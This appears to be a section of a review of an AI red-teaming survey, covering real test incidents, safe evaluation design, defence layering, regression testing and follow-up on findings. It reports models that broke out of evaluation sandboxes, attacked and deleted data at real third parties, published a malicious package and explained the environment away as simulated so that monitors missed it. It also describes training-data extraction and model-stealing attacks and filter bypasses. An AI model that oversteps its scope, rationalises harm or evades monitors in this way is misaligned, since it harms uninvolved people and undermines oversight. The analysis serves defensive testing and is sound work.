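The adversaries in the survey's threat model are people. In 2026, AI models caused harm during tests even though no one had directed them at their victims. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. This prompted Anthropic to review its past tests, and it described the review in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and examined the causes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

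All four incidents took place in exercises where a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did. Axios, in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The models also ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

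| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public store of Python software, and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security vendor's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Concluded at first that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it recognized the mistake |
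| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a similar name to the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort the task | Treated the systems as part of the exercise, with occasional doubts |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. When Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real, its behaviour didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when they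 added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

This is a company's assessment of its own models, although its conclusions are less favourable than those in its first account. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

The incidents don't fit the survey's list of adversaries well. Verma and colleagues mention adversarial agents and models that researchers trained to deceive, but Anthropic found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond its assigned task, so calling it an adversary would be misleading. A threat model could instead list the model's own actions as a separate source of harm, and record what the model can reach and what it might try if the permitted route is blocked. It should also name outsiders who could be harmed. The survey's four targets mostly concern the system under test, its owner and its users, but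 the victims here had no connection with the exercise.

How much this matters depends on the application. An assistant that can only search documents has little opportunity to attack anyone, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. But the company ran simulations of ordinary software and data work in which a model couldn't finish the task without probing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to probe or cross the boundary in about 60% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Any team whose product can run code or send messages should include a test like this.

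### Designing a safe test environment

The threat model should also include the test environment, which can connect a model without safeguards to the outside world. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as a single layer of defence. It now asks its testing partners to isolate the environment from the internet by default and to check that isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

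Partners must also confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that can't succeed within the rules is more likely to look for a way around them. They must phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if someone has left a connection open. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and may lead a model to treat the real internet as part of a simulation.

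Sealing the environment isn't always possible. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), these included using fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. For tests that need a connection, Anthropic wants a live monitor that is given the scope of the exercise and ends any run that exceeds it. The monitor has to check more than the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors that review this reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's explanation led them to classify the environment as simulated.

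Isolation also makes a test less realistic, which complicates testing the whole application. Anthropic recreated the break-in exercises in a simulation, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about these rates, partly because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they recognize a test.

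Most teams can reduce this problem by testing a full copy of their application, with working tools but invented clients, dummy accounts and no way to reach real recipients. The copy should behave as much like the real product as possible, including its delays and error messages. But a good result is weaker evidence if the model's reasoning shows that it recognized the test.

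## Turning findings into fixes and testing again

After testers find a failure, the team has to decide where to fix it. Verma and colleagues sort defences into three kinds. Extrinsic defences are added around the model, intrinsic defences change the model, and holistic defences combine several measures or redesign the system. The choice depends partly on access, because a firm that rents its model can add a filter but usually can't retrain the model.

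### Three places for a fix

Suppose testers find that hidden instructions in a company filing get the financial assistant to disclose a client's holdings. An extrinsic fix would be a guardrail that screens each filing before the model reads it. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, and the survey lists several free guardrails. But the firm pays for extra computing on every document, and the guardrail wrongly blocks some harmless filings.

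For an intrinsic fix, the survey cites Wallace and colleagues, who in 2024 trained a model to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's instructions take priority over retrieved text. Such a fix requires transparent access or a supplier willing to do the training, and the resulting new model needs another round of safety tests.

A holistic fix would use the tool isolation described earlier, so that the component reading the filings can't reach client records. The firm can do this without access to the weights, but it takes engineering time and may rule out useful features, such as comparing a filing with a client's portfolio in one step.

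According to the survey, some suppliers let customers make particular words more or less likely and also returned the probabilities of the most likely words. Carlini and colleagues used this combination to steal part of a commercial model. OpenAI apparently responded by returning probabilities that ignored the customer's adjustments, which made recovering the full set of probabilities very slow. Finlayson and colleagues then found a faster method, in which the number of requests grows with the width of the model's internal representation instead of the much larger size of its vocabulary. Verma and colleagues consider it safer to stop letting customers adjust word probabilities at all, because no known method recovers the full set without that feature. Only the supplier can remove the feature, and honest customers would lose it too.

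Almost any of these fixes can make a system refuse harmless requests. Verma and colleagues advise red teams to record such refusals alongside successful attacks. A model that refuses everything sensitive looks secure but is of little use, and people may turn to less safe workarounds.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in biology, Astra scored 0.998 for responding safely to the most severe requests, up from 0.943 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But its score for avoiding needless refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, though needless refusals doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. That is probably a good trade when the alternative is help with a biological weapon, but a firm whose assistant refused twice as many ordinary questions about filings might decide differently.

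### Whether layers fail together

Verma and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, so that one layer catches what another misses. They expect the layers' errors to be largely uncorrelated, and the benefit depends heavily on whether they are right.

If two filters each miss a share *p* of attacks, such as 10%, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the share that gets past both is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

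| Relation between the filters' errors | Attacks that pass both |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 3.7% |
| Both miss the same attacks | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.3, nearly four times as many attacks get through as a team would expect from independent filters. The second filter still stops almost two-thirds of what the first one misses, but it would add nothing if both missed the same attacks.

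In practice, some failures seem likely to be correlated because developers often train filters on similar data and work from similar lists of harms. An unusual attack may therefore get past all of them. OpenAI tries to avoid this in biology by training Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". That is sensible, but safeguards trained separately can still miss the same attacks.

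A team can measure how often two filters miss the same attacks by sending the same 1,000 attacks through each filter separately. If each filter misses 100, about 10 shared misses would suggest that the filters fail independently, while 37 would mean a correlation of 0.3. The test may still underestimate how many attacks get past both filters, because a persistent attacker will look for ones that do.

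Independent layers are better at stopping attacks, but they also wrongly block more ordinary requests, which annoys honest users. Two filters that each wrongly block 1% of ordinary requests will together block almost 2% if their errors are independent, but only 1% if they block the same requests.

Recent tests suggest that attackers who adapt can still get past many safeguards, but the cost depends on the model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a more than hundredfold difference in the cost of a reliable jailbreak across four leading models.

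### Blocking an exploit and leaving its cause

The survey gives reasons for repeated testing in several chapters. A fix may be too narrow, or the failure may return in a later version of the model. Fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when nobody intends harm, and a new tool or data source adds entry points that earlier tests didn't cover. Attacks also stop working as models change, which makes old results hard to interpret. If a saved attack fails against a new version, the team may have fixed the fault, or the new model may just respond differently to that wording.

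A data leak in ChatGPT shows how narrow a repair can be. In July 2023, Nasr and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt involved a word repeated many times. It sometimes stopped acting as a chatbot and produced passages from its training data, including someone's real email address and phone number. They report in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023) that they recovered several megabytes of this data for about $200, with only black-box access. In their strongest configuration, more than 5% of the output consisted of exact 50-token copies of training text (tokens are words or pieces of words).

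Existing tests would have missed the problem, because ChatGPT seemed to leak almost no memorized text under standard extraction methods. Its safety training had hidden that text without removing it, and the new attack made the model produce it about 150 times as often.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, from an exploit, which is an attack that uses the flaw. In their attack on ChatGPT, the flaws were that the model had memorized training data and could stop behaving like a chatbot. A filter for repeated words would block their exploit, but both flaws would remain, and someone could find another way to use them.

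Nasr and colleagues sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November. OpenAI then began to filter prompts with one kind of repetition. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) describe testing at Dropbox, a file-storage company that used OpenAI's models in its products. In January 2024 they found that a variant of the attack got past the filter and extracted memorized text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported the variant to OpenAI on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI had widened the filter.

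The five-day response was quick, and both filters were useful. But neither removed memorized text from the models, so a third variant remained possible. A deeper repair would have to change the training, for instance by removing duplicate documents, though deduplication can itself open a side channel. In a case like this, a team should record the exploit as blocked and keep the vulnerability open as a separate entry. Dropbox found the gap during a routine review of its own application, so it can be useful for customers to retest a supplier's repair.

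### Building a regression set

A regression set is a collection of earlier attacks that a team runs again after each change. For each attack, the team needs to save the input, any documents the model retrieved, the model's version and settings, and the result expected after the repair. Given the ChatGPT case, the set should also include variants of each attack. It should include harmless requests that resemble the attacks too, to catch repairs that block attacks by making the model refuse too much.

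Developers should include some attacks that they never trained the model on. If they train and test it on the same attacks, a pass may show only that the model has learned to recognize them. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data.

Comparisons between old and new models also need care, because OpenAI generated this set by attacking its earlier models, which were therefore bound to do badly on it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra on cybersecurity jailbreaks and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those attacks in the same way, part of the improvement comes from that choice.

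An attacker can also try more than once. In OpenAI's internal tests of planted instructions, the defence's average success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have got through at least once about 98% of the time before the improvement and 19% after it. Real attempts aren't independent, but a team that tests each attack once will underestimate the risk.

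All these rates depend on who or what judges the answers. Verma and colleagues warn that the classifiers used in automated testing have blind spots, and that attackers can manipulate a language model acting as a judge. They also cite Harandizadeh and colleagues, who found that reward models rate exposed personal information as less harmful than, for example, hateful content. A judge with that bias could mark a privacy failure as fixed when it isn't.

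False positives distort the results in the other direction. Suppose a repair cuts the true failure rate from 10% to 1%, and the judge catches every real failure but also flags 5% of acceptable answers. The measured failure rate falls only from 14.5% to about 6%, so the team may keep tightening a filter that already works. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions, including answers it passed, because any missed failures will be among those.

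### When a change seems unrelated to safety

Verma's later work on watermarks, which mark text as machine-written, is a good argument for repeating safety tests even after a change that leaves the model's weights alone. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested two kinds of watermark on seven models with 1.5 billion to 27 billion parameters.

The first watermark, KGW, divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before the model chooses each token, and makes the green ones more likely. A detector then counts the green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones by chance, and 80 would be almost five standard deviations above that. The division ignores meaning, so it can unintentionally make the words of a refusal more or less likely.

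The second, the Gumbel watermark, replaces the usual random choice of token with one that depends on a secret key. It changed the model's behaviour, even though it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys.

The researchers measured truthfulness with the TruthfulQA benchmark, counted unsafe answers across 14 categories of harm, and checked how often the models refused harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). Truthfulness fell in all four main models, more with KGW than with Gumbel.

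Watermarking's effects on safety varied by model. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but its needless refusals rose by 14.2% with KGW and 43.5% with Gumbel. Qwen2-7B's needless refusals fell by 7.0% and 9.1%, respectively, while its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. A team that counted only unsafe answers would have concluded that watermarking made Phi-3-Mini safer.

Their remedy is to generate two to four watermarked responses to each request and use a separate reward model to choose the best. With four responses, truthfulness matched or exceeded that of the original model in every case. Unsafe answers and needless refusals also fell, and detection of the watermark barely changed. If the reward scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses. Getting twice the gain that two responses provide would therefore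 take 16 responses, so there is little reason to generate many more than four.

The remedy requires the system to write several answers for each one it delivers, and it depends on a reward model that may have its own biases. The standard Gumbel method also gives the same answer every time for a given prompt and key, so the researchers had to add some randomness and give up the method's exact guarantee about probabilities. The comparison also slightly favors the remedy, because it sets the best of several watermarked answers against a single unwatermarked one, and choosing among several answers would probably have improved the original model too.

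The effect may be larger or smaller in a commercial product. Verma, Phan and Trivedi ran most tests at a temperature of 1.0, which makes word choice more random than the usual 0.7 or so, though they saw appreciable damage above 0.6. The models were also small by 2026 standards. But the direction of the change was hard to predict even for these models, so a team adding a watermark has to rerun the safety tests to learn its effect.

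### Who follows up

Someone has to be responsible for repairs and retests, but published accounts of red-teaming often don't make clear who. For *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, as well as the research papers discussed earlier. All six exercises found problems, and none led to a decision against release. Developers often gave few details of their repairs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the repairs had worked. Public responses to the research papers were mostly muted too. OpenAI's response to the repeated-word leak was a rare exception, but it made the changes only after publication.

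Feffer and colleagues relied on public information, and companies may repair more than they announce. Releasing a model after finding problems is reasonable if the repairs work. But they worry that, without a record of the repairs, red-teaming could become a stamp of approval. They say an internal team may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while outsiders can recommend it but usually can't enforce it. They suggest combining internal and outside teams, and disclosing both the recommendations and what the company did about them.

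They also offer red teams a bank of questions to start discussion. Before testing, a team should ask which version of the system it is examining, which guardrails are in place and how much risk is acceptable. During testing, it should ask who is on the team and whether their resources match a real adversary's. Afterwards, it should ask who will see the report, what the exercise cost, who is in charge of each fix, how anyone will know it works, and what will hold those people accountable.

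Verma and colleagues say that their threat model and classification of attacks answer some of these questions. This is fair for the questions that come before testing. For those that come afterwards, they mainly advise teams to keep records of attacks, variations and repairs, much as security specialists do in public databases of software flaws. They say much less about how to manage an individual finding.

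| Question | What the survey offers | What a team still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns a finding? | Tasks for the blue team as a group | A named person with the authority to get it fixed |
| How severe is it? | Advice to rank risks by application | A scale covering the harm, the number of people affected and how easily others could repeat the attack |
| When should the team retest? | After repairs and throughout development | Specific triggers, such as a new model version, fine-tuning, a changed filter, a new tool or a watermark |

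The Dropbox report shows why a team needs an agreed scale for severity. Breitenbach and Wood told OpenAI about the data leak and also reported that some short requests could keep GPT-4 working for more than ten minutes, which an attacker could use to exhaust a service. OpenAI confirmed the leak as a vulnerability but did not confirm the slow requests as a bug, although it introduced a time limit for them.

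By 2026 OpenAI had published more about how it follows up on findings. OpenAI states in the GPT-5.6 system card that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again, and that automated red-teaming continues after release. For Astra, it ran regression tests on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then a new round of automated attacks. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, and has a team on call around the clock to investigate new findings. These measures address severity and, to some extent, ownership.

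OpenAI's clearest example of finding a problem, fixing it and testing again is its response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It paused some training for two weeks, tightened isolation and monitoring, and strengthened its alignment training. It then took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the break-in had happened and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

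OpenAI tested its own repair here, and Astra may have behaved well partly because it recognized a test. In an update to the system card, OpenAI added that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Its jailbreak results are mostly overall rates, so an outsider can't follow a single finding from the first report to the retest. The Dropbox account is better in this respect because it gives the dates of the report and the wider filter, and the people who found the gap checked the repair themselves.
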